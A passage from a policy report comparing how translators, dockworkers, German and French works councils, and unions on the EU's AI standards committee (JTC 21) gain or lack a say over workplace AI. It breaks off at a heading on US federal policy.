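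More seriously, the guidelines let translators bargain but do not oblige agencies to bargain with them. The Commission will accept a joint refusal to work only if it judges, case by case, that the refusal is necessary and proportionate for reaching an agreement. Freelancers in the 2025 European survey still reported difficulty negotiating rates with large translation companies.

Collective organisation can still help. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026) analyses answers from 1,966 European translators of films and television and reports signs that organising could benefit them. The data are from 2022, before most clients had access to chatbots. In Germany, copyright law lets authors' associations agree pay rules with publishers, and literary translators have done so.

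### Exposure or bargaining power

| | Film and television writers | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Freelance translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the workforce | Mixed | Nearly all men | Mostly women in many countries |
| Exposure to generative AI | High | Low, except for clerks | Among the highest |
| Union coverage | Nearly all writing for the major studios | Container work at the ports that the contract covers | Almost none |
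| Ability to stop production | Yes, but it took months | Yes, within days | Almost none |
| Result | Rules on pay, credit and disclosure; discussion of training licences | Ban on full automation; agreement or arbitration on other technology | Clients decide |

Of the three groups, dockworkers have the strongest terms and translators the weakest, although translators are the most exposed to generative AI and dockworkers the least. The dockworkers' low exposure score is slightly misleading, because generative AI scores don't measure their exposure to cranes and driverless trucks. Dockworkers and translators both had good reason to demand a say over technology, but only the dockworkers could make it expensive for employers to refuse.

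A union may not be enough to protect workers. Bowker and Rodrigues report that the Canadian government's Translation Bureau plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030, even though its translators are salaried and have a union. Workers' bargaining power also depends on whether the employer can manage without them, and AI can reduce that power by making them easier to replace.

The dockworkers pass the tests of scope, presence and effect, and their say, the fourth test, comes close to agreement. The writers pass the same three but have only information and discussion on training licences. Freelance translators fail all four. Male freelancers in other trades have the same grievance, so much of this failure can be explained by self-employment rather than any special disregard for translators. That does not make the result fair, particularly when a screenwriter with a similar working life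 can bargain.

Sex could matter too, since the best terms went to a nearly all-male workforce. But Kaiser's nurses, a mostly female group with bargaining power, got a tool withdrawn. Sex and bargaining power also overlap as explanations, because women hold a disproportionate share of part-time, temporary and freelance work, where bargaining power is weakest.

These three occupations show that high exposure is not enough to win workers a say over AI. But because they were chosen for their different results, they can't show how much of the difference comes from strikes, the law, political support or sex. A better test would compare literary translators in Germany with those in a country without Germany's pay rules, since both groups do the same work. If only the Germans won terms on AI, bargaining rights would be the most likely reason.

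## Works councils in Germany and France

Employees in Germany and France can get a say over new technology without a strike, unlike dockworkers, who won theirs because they could stop ships. The law gives rights over it to the works councils that employees elect. A German council can hold up many AI systems until the employer agrees terms with it. A French council can only give an opinion, but French judges have suspended AI tools at several companies that did not ask for one.

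### What German law provides

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Südwesttextil, an association of textile employers in south-west Germany, lists the council's rights over AI in its position paper *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) and argues that they go too far.

| Subject | What the council gets |
|---|---|
| Planned use of AI | Information and consultation |
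| A system that could monitor staff | Agreement, or a decision by a conciliation committee |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, move or dismiss, including those written by AI | Agreement |
| Staff planning | Information and consultation |
| A major change to the business that harms many employees | Negotiation and, in some cases, a social plan (severance pay, retraining and similar help) |

Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an outside expert whenever it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. For other software, the council has to show that it needs one.

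The right to agree on monitoring is worded to cover devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 1975, however, the Federal Labour Court has applied it to any device that could be used that way, whatever the employer intends, because people who might be watched feel pressure to adapt. Most office software records who did what and when, so the right usually covers AI assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, as the law firm CMS explains in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*. The employer cannot go ahead alone, but the council has no permanent veto, because a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair settles any disagreement.

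German works councils have less power over job losses than over data about staff. If an insurer with 400 staff, 12 of them typists, buys a transcription system with company accounts, it needs the council's agreement on what the system records about its users and who can see those records. The council may get no more than a discussion about the typists' jobs, because courts usually consider the share of staff affected when deciding whether a cut is a major change, and here that share is only 3%. The council could offer a quick agreement on the records in return for retraining, but a conciliation committee ruling on the records could not order the insurer to retrain anyone.

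### ChatGPT on private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court gave the first German ruling on a works council's rights over ChatGPT. The employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, had published guidelines on its intranet that let staff use such tools. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), staff had to open and pay for private accounts, and the employer could not see who had one or what they used it for. In December 2023 the works council told the employer to block ChatGPT until they had agreed on terms. The employer refused, and the council applied for an injunction.

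The court turned the council down on 16 January. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, set out its reasoning, and they had a stake in the result because they acted for the employer. The council had relied on three rights to agree:

- **Conduct at work.** The court held that the guidelines concerned how people do their jobs, which an employer may decide alone.
- **Monitoring.** Private accounts gave the employer nothing to monitor. Browser records might have, but an earlier agreement already covered browsers.
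- **Health.** The council had not shown any specific risk to staff.

The court added that the employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but that a breach of this duty would not entitle the council to stop the tool.

The employer avoided the need for agreement by not providing accounts. If it had bought them for its staff, it would probably have had to negotiate, because suppliers often let the employer analyse how staff use such accounts, as Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) points out. The result is perverse for employees, who had to pay for the tool themselves and had less say over it. The ruling has limited practical importance, however, because it was an interim decision by a lower court on unusual facts, and even Südwesttextil accepts that it does not carry over to other arrangements.

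### Consultation before the tool in France

French works councils have no comparable right to agree on AI, but employers must let them give their opinion before deciding. This right to be consulted applies in companies with at least 50 employees and covers the introduction of new technology and measures that affect the size or structure of the workforce. The employer must provide precise written information, allow enough time to study it and give a reasoned reply to the council's comments. The employer can then go ahead over the council's objections. The process delays a deployment by a month, or two months if the council brings in an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*.

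If an employer skips this step, a judge can suspend the measure until the consultation has taken place, as the Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for employment cases, confirmed in November 2024. Three months later, the court in Nanterre, near Paris, used this power to suspend a company's rollout of AI tools. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* reports that the company told its council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council asked repeatedly for a consultation, but the company thought that informing it was enough. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in late September. By November the council was back in court because staff were already using the tools.

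The company argued that it was only testing the tools. The court found that all the employees concerned were using them at least partly, and so treated the "pilot phase" as a first stage of deployment. On 14 February 2025 it suspended the tools until the consultation was over. It also set a penalty of €1,000 for each breach and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages, according to an article by the lawyer Maïté Ollivier in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025). If the company had opened a consultation when it announced the tools in January 2024, it could have finished by the end of March, even with an expert involved.

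### Later rulings

Most French rulings since then have favored the councils, and the exceptions show where the limits are. The table begins with an earlier case that Ollivier also describes.

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Was consultation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, January 2024 | Trial of a platform that compared time spent on tasks with standard times | Yes |
| Nanterre, February 2025 | Several AI applications in a "pilot phase" | Yes, tools suspended |
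| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Yes, tools suspended |
| Paris, September 2025 | New version of a chatbot for personnel questions | No |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Software that records employees' skills and writes CVs | Yes, tools suspended |
| Paris, February 2026 | Four-month voluntary trial of Copilot | No |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | AI tools for journalists | Yes, tools suspended |

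The judge in Créteil was the first to class AI expressly as a new technology under the consultation rules, according to CMS's *L’IA suspendue*. In January 2026 the court in Nanterre went further, requiring consultation when the software company CS Group wanted to replace a program that already used AI. The judge accepted that the new software did not do substantially more than the old, but required consultation because everyone would use it, instead of two business units, and managers would draw on its data in annual reviews, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026).

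The penalties in that case were modest. If CS Group ignored the orders to consult and to suspend, it would owe €500 a day on each for at most 90 days. The maximum, €90,000, is about €40 for each of its 2,241 employees. A large company could treat that as a cost of moving quickly, though CS Group had already paused the software before the ruling.

The May 2026 appeal involved a specialist media company that regulated its journalists' use of ChatGPT through an IT policy and gave them an in-house assistant to transcribe recordings, correct texts and suggest headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court considers a technology new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. It made no difference that some journalists had already used AI on their own initiative. The Hamburg employer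 also relied on written rules for ChatGPT, but the German case depended on whether the employer could monitor staff, while the French court considered how the tools would change the journalists' work.

The Copilot ruling is the most worrying for office staff. The council had argued that the trial could devalue or eliminate jobs. The Paris court called this hypothetical and held that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health or safety. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the court also relied on the tool not being meant for particular tasks or posts. General assistants rarely are, but they can reduce the need for secretaries more than specialised tools can. If the employer then left secretaries' posts unfilled, as Local 34 says Yale does, the council might never be able to point to a decision to cut them.

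The ruling may not apply that broadly, because the trial was short and voluntary. The council had also argued that the trial was a major change to working conditions, not that Copilot was a new technology. CMS thinks the council would have lost on the new-technology argument too, because no foreseeable effect on staff had been identified. CMS advises employers, though, and its *Déploiement de l’IA* calls some of the reasoning in the councils' favour debatable.

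### What the AI Act adds

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. A right to be informed is the weakest degree of say, and this one applies to a short list of uses. In employment, those are mainly recruitment, evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and dismissal, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus*.

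The high-risk list covers AI that makes or informs decisions about workers, but not AI that does their work. A typist will have a right to be told about software that measures her output, but not about software that does her typing. A general text tool that lets a firm close its typing pool is not high-risk, and neither is a phone bot like Commonwealth Bank's, though either could become high-risk if the employer used it to rank the remaining staff.

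The rules for high-risk systems, which European technical standards will spell out for manufacturers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force. It postpones the obligations for AI used in employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

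In a French company with a council, the duty will add little, since the employer must already inform the council before introducing automated personnel systems. The duty will matter more to employees without a council, because the employer has to inform them directly.

### Who has a works council

In 2024, works councils represented 37% of employees in German private firms with at least five staff, down 13 percentage points since 1996, according to Böckler Impuls' *Hartnäckige weiße Flecken* (2025). It also reports that 42% of employees have neither a council nor a collective agreement. The 2023 figures by sector come from *Betriebliche Mitbestimmung 2023* (2024), in which the employers' association Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg summarizes a large official survey.

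| Sector | Works or staff council coverage |
|---|---|
| Public administration | 95% |
| Finance and insurance | 78% |
| Education | 67% |
| Health and social work | 55% |
| Information and communication | 36% |
| Transport and storage | 31% |
| Business services | 22% |
| Retail | 13% |
| Hospitality | 11% |

Clerks in German banks and insurers are far better represented than their American counterparts, of whom only about one in a hundred belongs to a union. Staff at firms that sell office work to others, which often include call centres and temporary agencies, are much less likely to have a works council. If a bank moves its phone service to such a firm, the same job may go from a sector with 78% works council coverage to one with 22%.

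Workplace size matters even more. Councils exist in 2% of workplaces with five to nine employees, 7% of those with 10 to 20 and 16% of those with 21 to 50. A medical receptionist in a small practice therefore rarely has one, even though coverage in health and social work as a whole is 55%. In France, the right to consultation on new technology does not apply in companies with fewer than 50 employees.

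Some workers have trouble forming a works council. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled that people who get their work mainly through an app can elect a council for their own area only if that area counts as a workplace or an independent part of one, according to a presentation published by the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026). Public employees have staff councils instead, under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the federal law on staff councils has no rules specific to AI, and that some observers want the legislature to add them.

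A council may also contain nobody who does the exposed work. The insurer with 400 staff would have nine council members, and a proportional share for its 12 typists would be 0.27 of a seat, in practice none. In councils of three or more, German law guarantees a share of seats to whichever sex is in the minority. This rule helps women in an engineering firm, but in an office where most staff are women it protects the men, and it reserves no seats for typists.

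### Do councils change anything?

Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitbestimmung wirkt*, cite studies showing that German works councils improve working conditions, secure wages and protect employees from losing their jobs. These studies concern councils in general, and firms with a council tend to be larger, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The French rulings are more direct evidence, but they show councils delaying AI tools, and none obliged an employer to change or abandon a tool once it had consulted its council. The rulings also leave out cases where a council got its way without going to court, so they probably understate councils' influence.

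German unions and employees' representatives are not satisfied either. Yasmin Fahimi, who leads the German trade union federation (DGB), says that firms often introduce AI badly, and in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) the federation calls for new rules on co-determination. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, Kuttner (2026) wants employers to be required to disclose a system's effects on employment, introduce it in stages from a demonstration to a full rollout, and spend part of the productivity gain on training.

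Employers complain mostly about delay. Südwesttextil says that negotiations and conciliation greatly delay the introduction of new software, and that companies now use dozens if not hundreds of systems. That number overloads councils too. A council that spent two working days on each of 100 systems would need 200 days, nearly a year's work for one person. The law firm Luther argues in *Dauerbrenner Software vs. Mitbestimmung* that the Federal Labour Court's broad reading of co-determination rights leads some councils to obstruct software on principle. Südwesttextil also says that regulation burdens small firms most, but few of them have a council, so co-determination can explain little of that burden.

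Südwesttextil proposes three changes to the law. An employer would need the council's agreement only for systems it actually uses to monitor staff, and only if they monitor much more closely than a person could. The council would also have to show that it needs an expert on AI, as it does for other software. The first change would spare councils much pointless work on harmless programs. But staff cannot easily tell whether a manager looks at the records, and the change would remove the council's best means of getting anything else, such as retraining for the typists. The third change is hard to reconcile with Südwesttextil's point that councils are overloaded. In July 2025 the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, asked instead for broader council rights, including a right to agree on performance targets.

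The two sides' complaints are more compatible than they seem. German works councils' strongest right covers almost any program that keeps a record of its users, however trivial, but not a system that removes jobs without monitoring anyone. If this right depended instead on a system's expected effect on jobs and working conditions, councils could ignore most routine updates and spend their time on the transcription system. Employers would have an incentive to play down those effects, so the rule would also need something like Kuttner's duty to disclose them.

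### Germany and France under the four tests

| Test | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Jobs are open to discussion, but the strongest right concerns monitoring | Jobs are covered, but a court dismissed fears of job losses from Copilot as hypothetical |
| Presence | Elected members, for 37% of staff in private firms with at least five employees | Elected members, with rights over new technology from 50 employees |
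| Say | Agreement on most office software, consultation on job losses | Consultation before the decision |
| Effect | Councils can hold up a system until there is a deal; the Hamburg council changed nothing | Courts have suspended tools, but employers can resume after consulting |

Workers have more say in both countries than in Australia, where the duty to consult began only after Commonwealth Bank had made its decision. In Germany or France, an elected body would represent the insurer's typists and would learn of the transcription system before they lost their jobs.

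The biggest gap is between large and small employers. It affects men in a small garage as much as women in a small dental practice, so it is not in itself evidence that the law gives women's jobs less weight. Outsourcing is harder to defend in this way, because a bank's call-centre staff can lose their council when the bank changes who employs them, while its remaining staff keep theirs.

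## The committee that writes the EU's AI standards

The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee it and make it accurate enough. The Act leaves it to harmonised standards to define how accurate is enough and what a recruiter must be able to see before overruling the ranking.

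Companies may ignore these standards, but they then lose the presumption that their products comply with the law and must prove it themselves. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pointed out in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following the standards can in practice be the only way to show compliance. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

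For AI, those organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which now writes the standards for the AI Act. The Commission sent its request in May 2023 and revised it in 2025, after the Act had become law.

### From first draft to legal effect

| Stage | Who takes part | Who decides |
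|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting recognised interest groups | The Commission |
| Drafting | Experts in five working groups | The experts, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country, through its national body | National bodies vote |
| Formal vote | National bodies | National bodies vote |
| Review | Commission officials | The Commission |
| Objection after approval | The European Parliament or a member state | The Commission |

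In the working groups, experts speak for themselves or their employers. Because the groups work by consensus, the people who attend regularly and arrive with a draft have the most influence. National delegations cast the votes, and each follows a position that its country's AI committee has agreed.

The first standard to get through this process was EN 18286, on how a company that makes high-risk AI should manage quality. The working group agreed on a text on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

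An argument over whether to write its own text had already delayed the committee by more than a year. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation from early 2025 by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large American technology companies pushed for it to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The international standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both committees said the international definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

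The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Technology companies had argued for the international standard, so the outcome is evidence that they don't control the committee. They still have an advantage when the committee starts from texts they know. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was working on in late 2024 were highly similar to international ones, and corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards whose editors are known.

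The Commission has observer status, and the seven officials it sends as advisers cannot vote or draft, but it has more influence on the drafting than this suggests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Late that year the Commission found that it could not approve the cybersecurity draft, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

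### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from naming each other or each other's employers when they repeat what they heard in meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who said they were involved or whom others described as involved.

| Group | Members found | Share |
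|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee's members. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on it, Amazon had two and Google at least one. These four American firms therefore had at least 11 members, nearly as many as all of civil society.

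In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform that outsiders cannot open. The Commission holds no record of members' affiliations, because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. In January 2025, however, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

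Both counts could be right, for any of three reasons.

- **Labels.** Even if all 29 "others" work outside industry, the non-industry members in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample number 65, or 45%. But "independents" in the questionnaire may include self-employed consultants. If seven of the 24 consultants described themselves that way, the non-industry total would rise to 72 of 143, just over half.
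- **Missing members.** The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If it was 200, the search missed 57. Non-industry members would be a majority if at least 36 of those 57 came from outside industry. Civil servants may well advertise their committee work on LinkedIn less often than consultants do.
- **Replies.** Members could choose whether to answer the questionnaire. Suppose 110 of 200 members came from industry and 40% of them replied, while 60% of the other 90 did. That would give 44 replies from industry and 54 from everyone else, so the minority would appear to be a majority of 55%.

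Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in which members list the committee online, but it acknowledged that its numbers would differ from the real ones. The Commission's figure comes from the committee itself, so in principle it is based on better information, but outsiders cannot check how many members replied or what counted as independent. Publishing the number of replies and the totals by category would settle most of the dispute without naming anyone.

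Neither count shows how many members represent workers. If all 13 civil society members did, they would hold 9% of the seats and represent every exposed worker, so the ratio of their share of the seats to their share of exposed workers would be 0.09. With a single seat, the ratio would be 0.007. The low ratio alone proves little, because a ratio of 1 would require giving exposed workers every seat, which would make no sense on a technical committee. The shortfall is also the same for secretaries, accountants and warehouse staff, because no occupation has its own seats.

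### What it costs to take part

National standards bodies usually charge a membership fee, and experts generally pay for their own travel and hotels. The time required is a larger burden. In late 2025 the working group on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of a single draft, which would take more than 100 hours to discuss at 15 minutes each. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

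A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. It can then argue for the same position in several national committees before the delegations meet, and have several employees in the same working group. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands in agreement, and said they turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, a consumer advocate who used to follow the committee, recalled seeing an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company.

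If fees, travel and staff time cost €10,000 a year per country, sending people to seven national bodies would cost €70,000. That is a trivial sum for Microsoft but about a fifth of the annual EU grant that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets for all its standards work.

Companies' advantage is greatest in the national committees, where delegations work out how to vote. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society, as did 4% of the French committee, compared with the 9% that Corporate Europe Observatory found on JTC 21 itself. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The rules require a delegation's leader to present the position that the national committee has agreed, so a Microsoft employee can't simply substitute the company's view. But the leader probably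 helped shape that position, and has some freedom in how firmly to defend it.

Small organisations can still have some influence. An official from one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work closely and five at most write the text. In a group that small, one well-prepared person from a charity or union can change a clause, but paying for that person for several years is difficult. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body on economic and social affairs, reported on a March 2026 hearing where Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described financial barriers for civil society and unequal opportunities to participate, especially at national level.

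### The trade unions' place

EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards work. They can take part in discussions but cannot vote, and the EU pays part of their costs. The amounts below are annual averages and cover all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding | Role on JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
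| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all five working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Active in several working groups; chairs the inclusiveness group |

ETUC gets less than 9% of the total, which is about €4.2 million. If an expert costs €90,000 a year including travel, its grant pays for four people to cover everything from machinery to AI. Natalia Giorgi, who has long represented ETUC in standards work, said that taking part in meetings and consolidating members' feedback is a full-time job.

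ETUC and Small Business Standards proposed the inclusiveness task group, which started in January 2023. The group ran the membership questionnaire and publishes a newsletter for people who cannot attend. It has also suggested ways to widen participation, but those are on the internal platform too. ETUC leads the group, which gives it influence over who joins the committee, while Small Business Standards has influence over what the committee writes because its working group drafts some of the most important standards.

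No figures on gender are public, although the questionnaire asked about it. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reports that the task group presented the results to about 200 registered participants at a meeting in Copenhagen that November. Corporate Europe Observatory did not count women and men. Women's share of the AI workforce is a poor guide to their share of JTC 21, which also includes lawyers, officials and consumer advocates. Even an equal number of women and men would not bring a payroll clerk's experience into the discussion, because a woman who manages compliance for a software company knows little about payroll.

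### Should industry have the largest role?

The Commission defends companies' role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialised knowledge, much of which is in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are sound for questions such as how to measure the accuracy of an image-recognition system, because a standard can protect people only if engineers can apply it.

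They are weaker where the answer depends on values. The Act requires the risk that remains after a maker's precautions to be "acceptable", and the standards will influence what counts as acceptable in practice. If a CV-ranking system rejects qualified women slightly more often than qualified men, an engineer can measure the difference, but no technical method can determine how large a difference is tolerable. Giorgi objected to leaving such questions to private organisations with a financial interest in the answers. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, conceded that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

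Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply rules to the committee like those for its own expert groups. These rules would make experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents public, require consultants to name their clients, and balance the interests on the committee. The Commission replied that its expert-group rules would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including the companies that make AI systems. It added that disclosing drafting documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that drafts have no legal effect until the Commission approves them.

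The Commission's reply addresses only the most ambitious version of the proposal and does not explain why the committee couldn't publish experts' employers while still letting them take part. CEN and CENELEC could not sell a list of affiliations, and many members already put theirs on LinkedIn. Privacy is a better objection, since some experts from small organisations may fear pressure if their names are public. The committee could address this by publishing employers without experts' names.

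Whether to publish the committee's minutes is a harder question. Experts might be less willing to compromise if their employers could read everything they said. But without published minutes, a worker harmed by a weak standard has no way to find out who weakened it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. She sent the Commission 13 questions, including how many JTC 21 members represented each kind of interest. The Commission answered that question with the unpublished questionnaire.

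European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and what it does to make the process inclusive. She still had concerns about transparency. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

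Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed their standards meaningfully and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The headline of her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised those suggestions.

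Anjinho's finding of no maladministration cleared the Commission of breaking the rules that apply to it, but did not settle whether the committee is balanced. Her suggestions are not binding. Her praise for the review carries some weight because she had inspected the documents, and because the Commission had rejected the international quality standard and sent the cybersecurity draft back for rewriting. But a review of whether a standard meets the Act's requirements would not catch its failure to address something the Act leaves out.

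New legislation could go further than the Ombudsman. The Commission has proposed replacing the EU's standardisation law with one that would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and open standards, welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), but it still has to pass through the EU's legislative process.

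### The faster procedures of October 2025

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip steps because the standards were badly late. On 30 September 2025 their technical board postponed all new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. In mid-October it allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. It also asked for small groups of experts who were already active to finish drafting the six most delayed standards. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.

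Dropping the formal vote probably makes little difference to unions, since they could not take part in it anyway. National bodies lose a second chance to vote, so large companies do too.

The drafting groups are more worrying because they favour people who already had time to be active, and an organisation that covers several working groups with one expert is more likely to see a text only when it is nearly finished. Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. The Commission supported the measures and attributed much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delay to keep the work at the international level, where companies are stronger. If so, finishing quickly would also deny those companies an advantage.

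In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation ANEC accepts that standards must arrive on time, but says this must not come at the expense of inclusiveness or transparency.

### What the standards leave out

Even if unions held half the committee's seats, it would have little scope to address jobs, because the Commission's request covers the requirements for high-risk systems, the maker's quality management and the procedure for checking compliance. Under the checklist the Commission uses to review drafts, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The standard for quality management systems is an exception because the Act requires makers to have one, but it applies to the company that provides the AI, and usually not to the employer that buys it.

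Suppose a bank buys software that scores its call-centre staff and uses the scores to choose whom to make redundant. The system is high-risk, so the standards would affect several features of it:

- which events the software records, and for how long a record is useful;
- how the maker tests whether the scores are accurate or biased;
- what a manager can see, and how easily the manager can overrule a score.

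These features could help a worker dispute her score or help a works council's expert find out what the software does. But no clause would determine whether the bank should score its staff at all, whether it should cut jobs, or whether the workers should have a say. The duty to tell workers about the system, in Article 26(7), falls on the employer and is outside the request.

Even these protections would not apply if the bank bought a phone bot instead, because such bots are not normally high-risk. The workers most exposed to replacement therefore get the least from the standards. Unions could propose a voluntary standard for assessing an AI system's effects on jobs before it is deployed. The technical board's decision of 30 September 2025 would have delayed such a project because the project would not have been directly linked to the Commission's request.

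This division of labour exists because product law lets a company sell the same system in 27 countries, while rules on redundancy and consultation differ between those countries and come from parliaments and collective agreements. A technical committee would be poorly suited to decide when a bank may close a call centre. Leaving redundancy and consultation out of the standards becomes a problem when governments treat compliance with the AI Act as if it also protected workers' interests.

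### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For the models behind systems such as ChatGPT, the EU at first used a code of practice instead of harmonised standards. Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. Outsiders therefore knew who was leading the work, unlike with JTC 21. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory called the arrangement at least as friendly to industry as the standards committee.

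The code is voluntary, and much of it deals with how a developer manages large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one commitment requires providers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking those risks. A typist's employer has no duties under the code, so even if it builds its transcription system on a model whose developer follows every commitment, it would still be free to decide alone what happens to her job.

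### JTC 21 under the four tests

JTC 21 fails the scope test because effects on employment are outside its task. It passes the presence test only weakly. Unions chose ETUC to speak for them, but a receptionist without a union has no representative there, and no occupation has its own. ETUC's say amounts to consultation, because it can argue and comment at every stage of drafting but can't block a text on which the national bodies agree. This consultation comes earlier than it did at Commonwealth Bank.

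The effect test is almost impossible to apply from outside the committee because the drafts and minutes are confidential. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. No published draft shows a clause that changed because a union asked for it, and a union that had won such a clause would find it hard to prove.

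Consumers are the fairest comparison for workers, because ANEC, which represents consumers, and ETUC, which represents workers, have the same legal status and neither can vote. ANEC gets 3.7 times as much money as ETUC and has experts in every working group. Consumers use many of the products that EU standards cover, which probably justifies more money overall. That reason is weaker for JTC 21, where recruitment and staff monitoring are among the main high-risk uses and affect workers. To that extent the committee gives workers too little weight, though this is as true for men in warehouses as for women in offices.

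## Federal AI policy in the United States

The European Union helps pay for a trade union representative on its AI standards committee. The US government has no equivalent, so exposed workers are heard only if the White House or Congress asks them. Since 2025, the White House has invited comments on a national AI plan and agreed on safety pledges with AI companies, and the House of Representatives has held hearings on AI at work.

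### Ten thousand comments

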